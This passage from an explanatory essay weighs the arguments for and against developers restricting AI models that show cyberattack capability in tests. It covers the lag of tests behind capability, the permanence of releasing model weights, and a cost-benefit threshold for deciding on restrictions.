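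The case for precaution is partly that tests lag behind capability. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and models improve a great deal in that time. Safeguards also take time to build, and a developer that has released a model's weights cannot take them back. If developers waited for proof that attacks had increased, they would act only after more victims had been harmed. That harm could come suddenly, as it did with NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017.

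Supporters of restraint reply that the tests leave out most of what determines harm. They usually omit defenders, and they cannot show whether criminals want the model or whether using it is profitable. The early phishing figures show that an obvious danger may not lead to a visible rise in attacks. Restrictions also hinder the people who defend networks. Jackson and colleagues, who favour thresholds, add that focusing on spectacular new attacks can distract developers from common ones that AI makes slightly easier.

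The best reply to the restraint argument is that past calm is weak evidence about much stronger models. The forum evidence predates the release of the models that solved Zero Energy. The absence of defenders in the tests also matters less for the many small organisations that have nobody watching their networks at night. Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss the view that broad testing works as an early warning, since a small technical change could suddenly make an unlikely attack practical. They agree that nobody can foresee every such change, but argue that researchers with limited time must still choose which dangers to study first.

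The best reply to the precaution argument is that "cannot rule out" is a very easy standard to meet. No test could rule out every dangerous ability, so a developer that acted on this standard alone would restrict every advanced model indefinitely. The benefits of a precaution need to justify its drawbacks, and the developer should say what evidence would lead it to lift the restriction.

Both replies are sound, and how much evidence is enough depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose a restriction costs $10 million in lost defensive work and is meant to prevent an attack that would cause $1 billion in damage. The restriction is worth imposing if it lowers the chance of that attack by more than one percentage point. Few analysts could reliably estimate that reduction from a hacking test, but analysts could often tell whether it was more likely to be ten points or a hundredth of a point.

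It also matters whether the decision is reversible. A company can lift a restriction on access within days if it later proves unnecessary, so strong test results may be enough to justify one. Releasing the weights of a highly capable model is permanent, which is a reason to ask for evidence about attackers and defences first. Some measures are worthwhile on either view. Better defences, for example, would also help against attackers who never use AI. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.
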